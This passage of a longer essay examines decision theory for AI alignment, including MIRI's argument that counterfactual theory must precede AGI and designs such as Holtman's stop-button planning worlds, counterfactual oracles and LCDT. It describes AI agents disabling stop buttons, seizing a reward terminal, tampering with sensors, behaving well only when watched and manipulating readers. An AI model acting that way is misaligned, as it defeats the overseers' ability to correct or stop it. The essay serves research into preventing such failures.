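Even if the skeptics are right that no convention about counterfactuals is the correct one, a system that compares its options still uses some convention, and its actions still affect people.

The two identical agents in separate rooms both defect if each holds the other's act fixed, and both cooperate if each lets the other's act vary with its own. Even if neither convention is correct, the pair that cooperates gets a thousand times as much. But designers would not always want the convention that gets the agents more. If the two agents were AI systems that had to check each other's work, their designers might want to prevent them from cooperating without communicating.

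As tailcalled points out, a person's freedom depends on what would happen if she chose differently, so a system that respects her freedom has to evaluate counterfactuals about her choices as well as its own. Suppose an assistant disables a "cancel" button because it is certain that its user won't press it. If the assistant is right, disabling the button doesn't change what actually happens, but the user could no longer stop the assistant if she tried. Someone has to decide whether the assistant takes that into account, with or without a deep theory to justify the choice.

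A skeptic can reasonably answer that designers will test their conventions and fix the ones that work badly, as they do with other software. This is sensible when mistakes are minor and easy to see. But anyone who denies that there is a correct theory and thinks every convention fails somewhere also needs separate evidence that the system won't encounter the situations where its own convention fails, or that such failures would do little harm.

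Realism also does little to settle the question, because a correct theory could exist without builders needing it. Steam engines were pumping water out of English mines a century before Carnot's theory of heat engines. Demski, whose work with Garrabrant supplied many of the puzzles above, has said that becoming a firm anti-realist about rationality would hardly change how important he thinks this research is. He thinks the nature of rationality matters to the theory of rationality, but has much less bearing on whether we need to understand rationality.

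## The argument that understanding must come before building

Researchers at MIRI have argued since 2014 that the builders of AGI need to understand what they are building beforehand, because they can't count on learning by trial and error. Engineers could learn that way from the steam engines that mine owners bought before Carnot published his theory of heat engines. When a boiler burst, it killed only the people near it, and engineers built the next one differently.

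Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in a research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that understanding must come before building. They made the argument for decision theory at more length in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Its abstract, included in MIRI's announcement *New report* (2014), calls the study of decision theory "necessary" for aligning systems smarter than people. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later explained in a short comment why the organization works on decision theory. In 2017 Nate Soares defended the wider program, which MIRI calls highly reliable agent design, against Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant. The program seeks a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and decide.

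Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Any system advanced enough to count as AGI will reason about what would happen if it acted in various ways.
2. Designers who don't understand this kind of reasoning work blind.
3. Some of the mistakes they make early on will look small but will last, and will be hard to undo.
4. Testing won't expose all of these mistakes in time.
5. No other line of research makes up for the missing understanding.
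6. So designers need to understand counterfactual reasoning before anyone builds AGI.

### What the designers need to know

Bensinger's claim is about the people who design AGI systems. He denies that MIRI works on decision theory to make the systems themselves "decision-theoretic". He thinks counterfactual reasoning is central to what anyone means by AGI, so a team without a decent grasp of it is "flying blind" more than it has to. Such a team can't tell in advance which kinds of design are worth pursuing, judge from a proposed design how safe the result would be, or trace a failure to its root cause.

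So Bensinger could be right even though successful AI systems contain no updateless decision theory. One critic said that neither this theory nor logical induction has much to do with understanding AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Someone replied that causal decision theory (CDT), game theory and probability theory have a lot to do with understanding how to build such systems. But the critic also predicted, with less confidence, that agent foundations wouldn't help people understand the first powerful AI systems. That prediction does conflict with Bensinger's view, because it is about what designers will find useful.

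Any system that compares its options in some way satisfies the first premise. This premise matters more if the system will also face Newcomb-like problems, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a reason to expect some inside the laboratory. A system's programmers know its inner workings. Suppose they predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, and cooperate only when they expect it to. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a system that treats the prediction as depending on its choice does better by cooperating when accuracy is above 75 per cent. That system would therefore cooperate with its programmers, while one that follows CDT would defect.

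Soares and Fallenstein want designers to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and exactly why that system should solve it. Designers can't know why a particular system should work until it exists, but Soares and Fallenstein think theorists can work on understanding the problem now. Understanding the problem of making decisions means being able to say which action is best, given a description of a world and an agent in it.

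A story in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows what designers might otherwise get wrong. An AI system trades shares, and there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether the scandal has happened. She may then write to the system, explain her method and ask for $100 million. She writes if there is no scandal and she predicts that the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't.

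A system that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) pays. Once it has the letter, paying would be a sign that there is no scandal and that it will lose only $100 million, while refusing would be a sign that it will lose $150 million. But the payment has no effect on the scandal. The researcher knows that this system pays, so she writes to it whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 per cent of the time. In millions of dollars, the average losses from the two policies are

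$$\text{pay: } 0.996 \times 100 + 0.004 \times 150 = 100.2 \qquad \text{refuse: } 0.004 \times 150 = 0.6$$

A system that follows CDT refuses to pay here, because paying causes nothing except the loss of the money. But another researcher can exploit such a system. He has a virus that, once released, will cost both him and the system at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is almost sure that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the system less than refusing, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which he would not have done if he had expected the system to refuse.

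In both stories the system could have exactly the goals its owners want and still lose their money because of how it evaluates its options. That is a good reason for designers to study counterfactuals. But Soares and Fallenstein identified both faults without a finished theory of counterfactuals, and a design team could do the same. The requirement in Bensinger's comment, which includes a passage from Soares, is much less than a definitive answer. It is an understanding of "roughly what counterfactuals are and how they work" before anyone makes design decisions that are effectively irreversible.

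### Small mistakes that last

Dewey wrote in his 2017 summary of the argument that even minor mistakes in an advanced system's design were likely to cause catastrophe. Soares preferred a different premise, that developers can make many mistakes early in a design that look small but leave the system extremely difficult to align. He doesn't expect AGI code to be free of bugs or proved safe. In his view, a serious flaw will most likely stop the system from working or make it misaligned in a way its developers can easily see.

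He compares these mistakes to a decision about text in the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a byte whose value is zero, rather than store the text's length at the front. A simple copying routine keeps going until it reaches that zero, whether or not the destination has room. If a program has set aside 8 bytes for a name and someone enters 12 letters, the copy takes up 13 bytes, including the final zero. The last 5 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully may be able to take over the program. Soares notes that the decision was still a major source of security holes decades later.

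C's use of a null byte to mark the end of a string shows how a small choice can have lasting effects, but it is a poor example of missing theory because C's designers knew the alternative. BCPL, an ancestor of C, stored a string's length at the front, and they chose what seemed more convenient. They did not foresee how many strangers would send hostile text to C programs. The total damage has been enormous, but it came from many separate failures, and people have been able to repair one program at a time.

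AGI would be worse only if nobody corrected the mistake. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that an intelligent system would only partly correct its own way of making decisions. In cases like Newcomb's problem, a system that follows CDT wants a repair that comes early enough to affect the prediction.

But suppose the researcher with the virus has already stolen the system's original code. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it can never pay. It should do so, because the researcher would work out from the stolen code that the system makes itself immune, and he would leave it alone. According to CDT, however, the rewrite achieves nothing, because the researcher's prediction depends on the stolen copy, which the system can no longer affect. If the copy would leave itself unprotected, the threat will come anyway, and a system that can't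 pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. A system that followed CDT and was certain of this would spend as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

So a self-improving system that starts with CDT would stay vulnerable to anyone who holds an early copy of its code. EDT has a similar weakness. This is a strong argument against expecting good decision-making to emerge automatically as systems become more capable. The argument is weaker if developers can still retrain the system, because they could remove the fault if they noticed it, even without a full theory of counterfactuals.

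Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose ideas Dewey drew on, doubts that near misses matter so much. He thinks the right interpretation of what people want is surrounded by a huge range of others that are good enough. In his view, a system that starts with any of these will do things like ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and these habits will eventually lead it to the right interpretation. Even the vaguest understanding of people, for example, is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Christiano is writing about a system's understanding of what people want, whereas the stolen-code example is about how a system evaluates its options. But if a system really defers to its users, it should accept a repair they ask for, even one that CDT advises against.

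### What tests can miss

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate why testing isn't enough with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. A program that imitates evolution had to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose signal repeats regularly. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. A system smarter than people could find far stranger plans, so Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive tests and a gut feeling that the system will keep working do not justify trusting it.

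The example supports theory less than it seems to, because a formal analysis of the circuit would probably have missed the radio too. Whoever wrote the analysis would have had no reason to include the nearby computers. People learned about the trick by running the real circuit and examining it. A general theory of good decisions might still help in situations that nobody has listed, since it would specify what a system should do with whatever it discovers. But it would have to cover the actual machine in its actual surroundings, and Soares and Fallenstein leave that part of the work until the machine exists.

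A better reason to distrust tests is that a system might behave well while it is weak and misbehave once it is powerful enough to get away with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Dewey agreed that earlier systems wouldn't reveal failures of this sort. But he thought it more likely that some informative failures would appear early than that all of them would appear only once systems were extremely powerful. He also thought that researchers who were looking would notice if a failure called for deeper theory. He acknowledged that the warnings might be too rare, too late or too hard to interpret. His view that there would be some warning is consistent with the fourth premise, which requires only that one serious mistake go unnoticed.

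Soares's forecast depends less on hidden mistakes. He told Dewey that a safety-conscious team would most likely fail in one of two ways. Either it couldn't build AGI at all, or it could easily tell that its system was misaligned but couldn't work out how to align it in a reasonable amount of time. In the second case, the team's tests have revealed the problem. The team can keep the system switched off, but it still can't align it, and other teams may be less patient. Earlier understanding would then be valuable mainly because it would save time when time was short.

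Soares says that MIRI picks basic problems because it expects solving them to help in a general way with many kinds of failure. He denies any one-to-one correspondence between the problems and the failures, and he does not claim that a theory of counterfactuals would prevent a particular accident. Researchers study logical uncertainty, for instance, because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to handle it. This puzzled Dewey, since Soares had also said that MIRI often concentrates on failures that are easy to foresee. A further reply on MIRI's behalf gave examples of such failures. A system's goal might match the intended one while the system is weak but diverge from it later, or a system might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. On this account, a better grasp of counterfactuals would make the first AGI systems easier to understand, which would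 help people deal with all such failures.

This is a reasonable way to choose basic research, but it makes the argument hard to test. Neither an accident nor a long run without one would show whether developers had needed a theory of counterfactuals.

### Chess, probability and rockets

Nobody can yet compare how AGI builders fare with and without a theory, so the argument relies on the history of other technologies.

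Soares and Fallenstein begin with an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, the position determines neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply, so Poe concluded that a mere machine could not play.

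In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play in chess in terms of a tree. Each position branches into those that one move can reach, and so on to the end of the game. A player can find the best move by working backwards from the final positions, assuming that each side always picks its best branch. Nobody can build the whole tree. If each side always has 30 moves to choose from, three moves by each already produce 30⁶ lines of play, or 729 million. But a program can search part of the tree and estimate the value of the positions where it stops. Its designers know exactly what it is estimating, which is the value that working backwards through the whole tree would give those positions.

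In chess, the theory did come before strong programs that played the whole game, and it has lasted. AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself, but it still searched a tree of moves. Simple cases didn't need the theory. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that could win the ending of king and rook against king by following a few fixed rules. The worst result of building without the theory was bad chess. The analogy also leaves out the hard part of the problem, which is the disputed question of what would happen if an embedded agent acted differently. The rules of chess already answer that question for a player's moves.

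Bensinger draws a comparison with probability theory. He says that with enough trial and error, people might build a machine that reasons well under uncertainty without understanding probability, as evolution did when it produced human beings, but they would have little idea which designs to try or why one had failed. Mathematicians had worked out the basics of probability by the end of the seventeenth century, long before anyone tried to build AI. But governments had not waited for the theory before selling life annuities, which pay out every year until a named person dies. In the 1690s England sold them at one price for people of all ages, although a child could be expected to live decades longer than a man of seventy. This was expensive for the Treasury but not catastrophic.

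Evolution's success shows that good reasoners can arise without any theory of reasoning. It also suggests that a capable reasoner may not share the aim of the process that made it. Soares and Fallenstein observe that people don't start to abhor contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. But nothing suggests that a better theory of probability would have prevented this mismatch.

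Soares compares counterfactuals with gravity. Most of the work of building a rocket looks nothing like the discovery of an inverse-square law, but someone who knows the law will find the work vastly easier. Isaac Newton published it in 1687, 270 years before the first satellite. A formula that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903 shows how theory can guide a design. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed v, and the rocket weighs m₀ with its fuel and m₁ without it, then ignoring gravity and air resistance it gains a speed of

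$$\Delta v = v \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Bensinger has in mind the kind of help that the rocket equation gives engineers, which is to rule out a whole class of designs before anyone tests them. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one. With gunpowder, which gives roughly 1 kilometre per second, it would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much.

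But *An extended rocket alignment analogy* describes how much else engineers needed. Chemistry narrowed down the possible fuels, but people still had to try them. One oxidizer, tetranitromethane, tended to explode and blow off a few fingers. Fuels with an oxidizer in the same molecule exploded at random, and engineers mostly abandoned them. Some parts of the spacecraft had to withstand temperatures from −155 to 1,650 degrees Celsius, which took new materials and a lot of testing. In 1800 someone might have guessed that better chemistry and orbital mechanics would help people reach the Moon, but scolding chemists for not working on the Moon directly would have been a mistake.

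In rocketry, the central theory came long before the machines, while much of the chemistry came from dangerous experiments. Explosions killed and injured people, but the survivors could try again. A theory of motion also shows engineers what to adjust, such as the speed and direction of launch. It is less clear what the designers of an AGI would adjust once they knew how an ideal agent decides, because the AGI's behavior would also depend on its goals and on what it perceived.

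A lack of theory didn't lead to a disaster that people couldn't recover from in any of these cases, including text in C. History could hardly include such a disaster on the scale that worries MIRI, because no one would have survived to record it. The analogies therefore mostly support the claim that theory is useful. The claim that mistakes with AGI will be harder to recover from has to rest on arguments about AGI itself.

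### Dewey's doubts and Soares's reply

Dewey shared many of MIRI's concerns. He found CDT and AIXI unsatisfying as descriptions of how an AI system should reason. He agreed that people might be unable to intervene in some systems after a certain point, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He wrote that people should be very worried if they had no description of an advanced system that gave them confidence in it, but he doubted that highly reliable agent design would provide one.

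Dewey's main objection is to the second premise. A theory can give designers the understanding they lack only if it describes the systems they build, and Dewey had found no instance where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought early advanced systems might well resemble the machine learning of the time, and he gave MIRI's work about a 25 per cent chance of applying to them. Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Some were impressed by particular results, but after the reviews Open Philanthropy thought the work had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other technical research.

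Dewey considered whether outsiders had failed to see the value of unfamiliar work. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, yet professional philosophers had been slow to take it up. He had the judgment of a few philosophers to support that belief, but nothing comparable from AI researchers. He disputed the fifth premise, arguing with about 75 per cent confidence that training systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising.

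Dewey also estimated the chance that MIRI's program would help. If it reached maturity and researchers did relatively little other work on alignment, he gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping them build aligned systems around the time when advanced AI first became possible. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after accounting for other alignment work. These are one person's estimates from 2017, and he thought it very likely that parts of his assessment were wrong. If the program's results were required for alignment, they would certainly help, so anyone who accepts the second estimate can't give more than about a 10 per cent chance that they are required. Dewey still wanted to fund some of the work, partly because few other people would do it and partly because he respected the researchers who disagreed with him.

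Soares answered that AIXI was a poor example. He said it had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, and added little for someone who knew those ideas. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl. He took the fact that theories like theirs apply to AI as a sign that AI is the kind of problem that has a basic theory. He expected a good account of logical uncertainty to be useful in the way that Bayesian justifications already are in machine learning.

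A common technique shows what such a justification provides. Engineers who fit a neural network to data often add a penalty for large weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. If the network with weights w predicts f(xᵢ) and the true value is yᵢ, they minimize

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

When λ = σ²/τ², the weights that minimize this are also the ones a Bayesian with certain assumptions would find most probable after seeing the data. The assumptions are that the errors in the data follow a bell curve with variance σ², and that the weights, before any data are seen, follow one centred on zero with variance τ². This explains why the penalty helps, and why it should be larger when the data are noisy. But an engineer can also try several values of λ and keep the best, since a bad one wastes only some computing time. The theory would matter more if the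 engineer could try only once.

Deep learning has since given both Dewey and Soares some support. The leading AI systems are large neural networks that learn from huge amounts of human writing, and then from people's judgments and other rewards. Their developers didn't derive them from axioms for ideal reasoning, and the usual training methods don't use functional decision theory or logical induction, so Dewey's guess about what advanced systems would look like has held up well so far. But training does rely on probability theory. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next piece, a measure from Shannon's information theory. So partial theories of reasoning have been very useful, as Soares said, even though developers have done without a complete one.

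Deep learning also makes Bensinger's description of designers working blind look more accurate. A developer can read every weight in a network without learning how it compares its options, or whether it does so at all. But a theory of ideal counterfactual reasoning wouldn't reveal what a particular network computes. It might help investigators by telling them what to look for, but much of the knowledge they lack is about the network itself.

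### From useful to required first

The first two premises are enough to show that a better understanding of counterfactuals would be useful, provided the theory applies to the systems people build. If advanced systems compare options, designers who know how such comparisons go wrong should make fewer mistakes. Dewey's low estimates are about how much this would help.

The argument shows that the theory is required only if the fifth premise holds without exception. According to Dewey, MIRI's researchers left some room for an approach that would make their program unnecessary, but they didn't know of one. Their not knowing of one is a good reason to work on the problem, but weak evidence that no other approach exists. Soares and Fallenstein don't always claim that the theory is required, either. The word "necessary" appears in the abstract announced in 2014, but in the agenda they write that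 progress would make aligned systems "markedly easier" to design, and that systems built from poorly understood heuristics are unlikely to be alignable.

To show that the theory must come first, the argument also needs the premise that developers could build AGI without it. If they couldn't, leaving the theory for later would pose little danger, because AGI would have to wait too. Soares and Fallenstein supply this premise. They think that causal reasoning, despite its faults, might be good enough for building a system smarter than people, though not for aligning one. The success of deep learning makes the first half of this more plausible, but is little evidence for or against the second.

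The other missing premise is that developers who had built such a system couldn't keep it under control while they, or the system, worked out the theory. Soares and Fallenstein accept this only in part, since they allow that people could leave some problems to early systems whose research they trust. They want people to first solve the problems whose solutions a minimal reliable system would need, and they propose decision theory as one of these.

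*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also considers what to do if nobody finds a satisfactory theory in time. Developers might decide that CDT is good enough to start with and look for something better later. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the developers would still have to locate the machine's action among its transistors, specify which policies are available to it, and decide how it should allow for parts that break or overheat. This would take more research on decision theory, but the aim would be a treatment of counterfactuals that works for one machine and that the developers can correct later. They could write much of it into the design themselves.

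## Designs in which engineers stipulate the counterfactuals

Some engineers have stopped looking for the correct counterfactuals and instead choose ones that make a system safer, even if they are plainly false. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes several such designs. Holtman is also the commenter who told Leong in January 2022 that he rejected Newcomb's problem as a test.

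### A separate world for planning

Holtman begins with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. A model of the game can serve as a theory or as a specification. If the dice show 1 and 1 and the player writes down 12, then the model is wrong if it is a theory, but the player made a mistake if it is a specification. One can also write a second model in which the red die has a six on every face, so that the average score is 9.5 instead of 7. The second model stipulates this result, so nobody has to discover what would really happen if the die were different. Pearl mostly uses causal models as theories about the world, but Holtman uses them to specify agents.

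His agents involve two worlds. The learning world is the one the agent acts in, and the agent keeps a record of what followed each of its actions there. From this record, a learning system builds a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The designers put this function into a planning world, add a reward function, and change the planning world wherever they want it to differ from reality. The agent then finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the planning world and does in reality what that policy recommends:

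$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{planning world}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big], \qquad \text{real action} = \pi^*(s)$$

Here s is the current state, R is the reward at each step, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The agent builds a new planning world at every step. In the simplest example, this world ends after a fixed number of steps, although the real agent keeps running. The agent then has no reason to start a scheme that yields reward only after that point.

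The emergency stop button shows what the method can do. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none otherwise. Disabling the button subtracts 1 point. If the agent leaves the button working, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it before the agent finishes.

| | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in the real world | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
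| Planning in a world where a press changes nothing | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

An agent that plans with an accurate model disables the button, as it would whenever the chance of a press was above one in ten. In Holtman's design, the real agent contains code that stops it after a press, but the agent in the planning world lacks that code and keeps working. Disabling the button therefore gains nothing in the planning world, however likely a press is, so the real agent saves the 1, leaves the button alone, and stops if someone presses it.

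This agent calculates that leaving the button alone is worth 10, when it is really worth 5. The designers intend this error, and they don't need logical counterfactuals to describe it, since a machine without the stopping code is possible. Holtman uses the same method for a time limit and for a switch that stops the agent if its expected reward in the planning world rises above a threshold. He intends the switch to protect against a sudden jump in the agent's power.

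Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button limits its reward and remove it. He says this confuses the agent in the planning world, which maximizes the reward, with the real agent, which only carries out whatever action the calculation returns. He seems right about systems that really have this structure, but his answer would be weaker for a neural network that had only learned to imitate such a system, because its designers might not know what it was calculating.

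Another of his agents has a terminal through which its owners can replace a faulty reward function. Suppose the agent can either make paperclips, for a reward of 10, or type in a reward function that gives 10<sup>10000</sup> at the next step. Without a special planning world, it will type in the new function, and it would fight its owners for the terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. Holtman therefore has the agent plan in a world where the function currently in the terminal scores all future steps. Typing in another function no longer increases the planned reward, so the agent makes paperclips. If the owners install a new function, the agent uses it the next time it plans.

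### Incentives that remain

The stop-button design removes only the direct incentive to interfere with the button. The planning world still contains models of people, and an agent that wants paperclips might do well there by threatening these people, who may be more likely to give in if they can't reach the button. If a successful threat added 3 to the value of the task, disabling the button first would be worth 12, compared with 10 for leaving it alone.

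The terminal has a similar problem. The agent has no incentive to influence the signal the terminal sends, but it might take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap nearby. In simulations of an earlier design that behaves the same way, the people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work. The real terminal worked, so the agent was planning for a conflict that existed only in the planning world its designers had specified.

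The agent might also tamper with the sensor that counts its paperclips. Holtman proposes capping the reward, so that tampering can never be worth more than some amount B, and fining the agent 200B if an alarm detects it. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection is then worth at most

$$B - 0.01 \times 200B = -B$$

so it isn't worth trying. This relies on the agent estimating the risks well. It also doesn't stop the agent from building a second, more powerful machine to help with its work. The second machine would probably have no stop button, and stopping the first wouldn't stop it. Holtman says the general problem of stopping such machines is unsolved. He doesn't think any technique can reduce the risk to zero, so he recommends several independent layers of protection.

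His designs therefore aren't enough to show that a system is aligned. But a definitive theory of counterfactuals wouldn't remove most of these dangers either. An agent with accurate expectations could still want the scrap metal, and in the table above, the agent with accurate expectations is the one that disables the button.

### An oracle that expects no readers

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still affect the world. If people trust it, its prediction that a bank will fail might frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and so cause the failure. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) also assumes that some answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that the oracle would prefer being released to anything else.

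In their design, a random event decides what happens to each answer. Most of the time, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the answer for accuracy. Call this second event E. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, a suitable score is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation. The oracle receives this score only if E happens, so its best answer is

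$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$$

The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when someone reads the answer.

People usually read the answer, so the oracle is usually describing something that doesn't happen. Ordinary conditional probability is enough for this, because E is a physical event with a real chance of happening, perhaps one in a thousand, so the oracle never has to divide zero by zero. The random device works independently of the oracle's reasoning, so E doesn't suggest that the oracle has a fault, as an unexpected right turn did for the agent on its way to the grocery store.

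Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For instance, if people saw a prediction of 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, it made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. As intended, the network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when people could see them. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people saw its predictions would have predicted 10.5 for the company in this example, because the profit would then have been 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

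The method has drawbacks. People learn what would happen if they got no answer, which is useful for a warning but may not be what they want to know. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden, or the system can't score the oracle. The oracle also learns only from the rare cases in which its answer is hidden.

Holtman proposes a version in which the real answers always appear, and only the people in the planning world see a blank screen. People can then use every answer, but the learning system has to predict how they would react to a blank screen without ever having observed that reaction. It might learn from times when they received an answer to some unrelated question. This is an ordinary problem of prediction from limited data, and engineers can either accept it or hide some real answers.

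The original design fails if people who lose an answer ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle is then predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. If both oracles run the same program, the first might reason that the second will give the same answer it does. An oracle that reasoned this way, as FDT does, could gain by making self-fulfilling predictions, even though nobody reads its own answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the problem by telling users not to ask again.

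### Agents that believe they influence nobody

Deception works by changing what someone else does. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Evan Hubinger and a co-author, 2021) therefore proposes an agent that plans as if it couldn't influence anyone else's decisions (LCDT stands for "lonely CDT"). The agent has a causal diagram that labels every decision by a person or machine. Before it chooses, it finds each path from its choice to someone else's decision, or to one of its own future decisions, and cuts the last arrow. It then replaces each of those decisions with a fixed expectation that doesn't depend on its choice.

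One of their test problems involves an agent that can't tell whether an overseer is watching. If it misbehaves while watched, it gets 1 and the game ends. If it behaves well, it goes on to a second situation where nobody is watching and misbehaving pays 4. Behaving well there pays nothing. The agent forgets the first situation, so it has to misbehave with the same probability d in both. On average it gets

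$$d + 4d(1-d)$$

which is highest when d is 5/8. An agent that plans this way behaves well in front of the overseer three times in eight, because this gives it a chance to misbehave unseen. (The post gives one third as the usual value of d, which is the answer to a similar puzzle with different payoffs.) An LCDT agent expects the overseer to respond in the same way whatever it does, so it has nothing to gain from good behavior and always misbehaves. Its designers want this, because they can then discover its bad incentives during training.

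What makes an LCDT agent honest also severely limits what it can do. It can't usefully ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to have any effect. If a person decides its reward, it has no reason to try to please her. Hubinger and his co-author therefore propose using LCDT mainly for simulators, which predict what a person or group would say after careful thought. A simulator doesn't have to influence the people it imitates.

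In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman argued that the agent's beliefs would become incoherent. Suppose it is deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying. It knows the fire would destroy the kite, but it has to keep its old expectations about what the person will do. It might therefore be 99 per cent sure that the kite is gone and 80 per cent sure that the person is still flying it. Hubinger was willing to accept this, because the contradiction arises only when the agent makes a decision and doesn't affect what it learns. Collman answered that such an agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it would expect its future self to carry on as before.

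Holtman, who also took part, pointed out that the calculation would still return a score for every action, though the score might be rubbish. He thought his own planning worlds were more coherent because they require the agent to suppose only that its computer runs different software. That seems to be an advantage. The kite example also shows that engineers who stipulate counterfactuals can't stipulate just anything. They can test whether a stipulation produces sensible behavior, even if they don't believe there is a correct theory to compare it with.

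### Models that mistake their actions for evidence

The oracle and the stop button use counterfactuals to remove an incentive, but engineers can also use them to correct an error in a system's reasoning. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence. A model trained to predict an expert's actions can also act, by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next. Ortega and colleagues showed that acting this way can go wrong even if the model's predictions are perfect.

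Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model that has watched the expert but can't see inside the boxes learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize:

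$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{opens box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The second calculation is right because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice didn't. Pearl's intervention removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice, so the model's choice is not evidence about the location. The same correction applies to the person who forces the barometer down by hand.

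The error can get worse over time. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knew which was best and played it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. At the start, the model gives each machine a one-in-five chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, the chance that machine 3 is the best becomes

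$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

So the model becomes more confident in the machine after losing, because it mistakes its own choice for expert advice. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it no longer uses the numbers 0.6 and 0.1, and the chance falls to about 8 per cent. In two of three simulated games of 20 rounds, the uncorrected model got stuck mainly on a bad machine. The corrected model found the best machine in all three. Three games are too few to estimate how often the failure occurs, but the formula shows why it happens.

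Ortega and colleagues think the same error can affect conversations. They imagine a fast-food assistant that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu. A customer tells it there are only tacos. It agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers, because it treats its own earlier statement as information about the menu. To prevent this, a model should treat the customer's words as observations and its own as interventions. Ortega and colleagues describe a way to train this distinction. The model acts, and an expert then says what he would have done in the same situation. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, while its own action, right or wrong, becomes part of the history.

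Existing theory can correct this practical mistake about counterfactuals if someone knows the causal diagram and an expert can respond to the model's actions during training. Ortega and colleagues say that learning the distinction from recordings alone is an open problem, because a recording doesn't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistake. They expect the error to be small when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Their evidence comes from simple worked examples, so it doesn't show how often large language models make this mistake.

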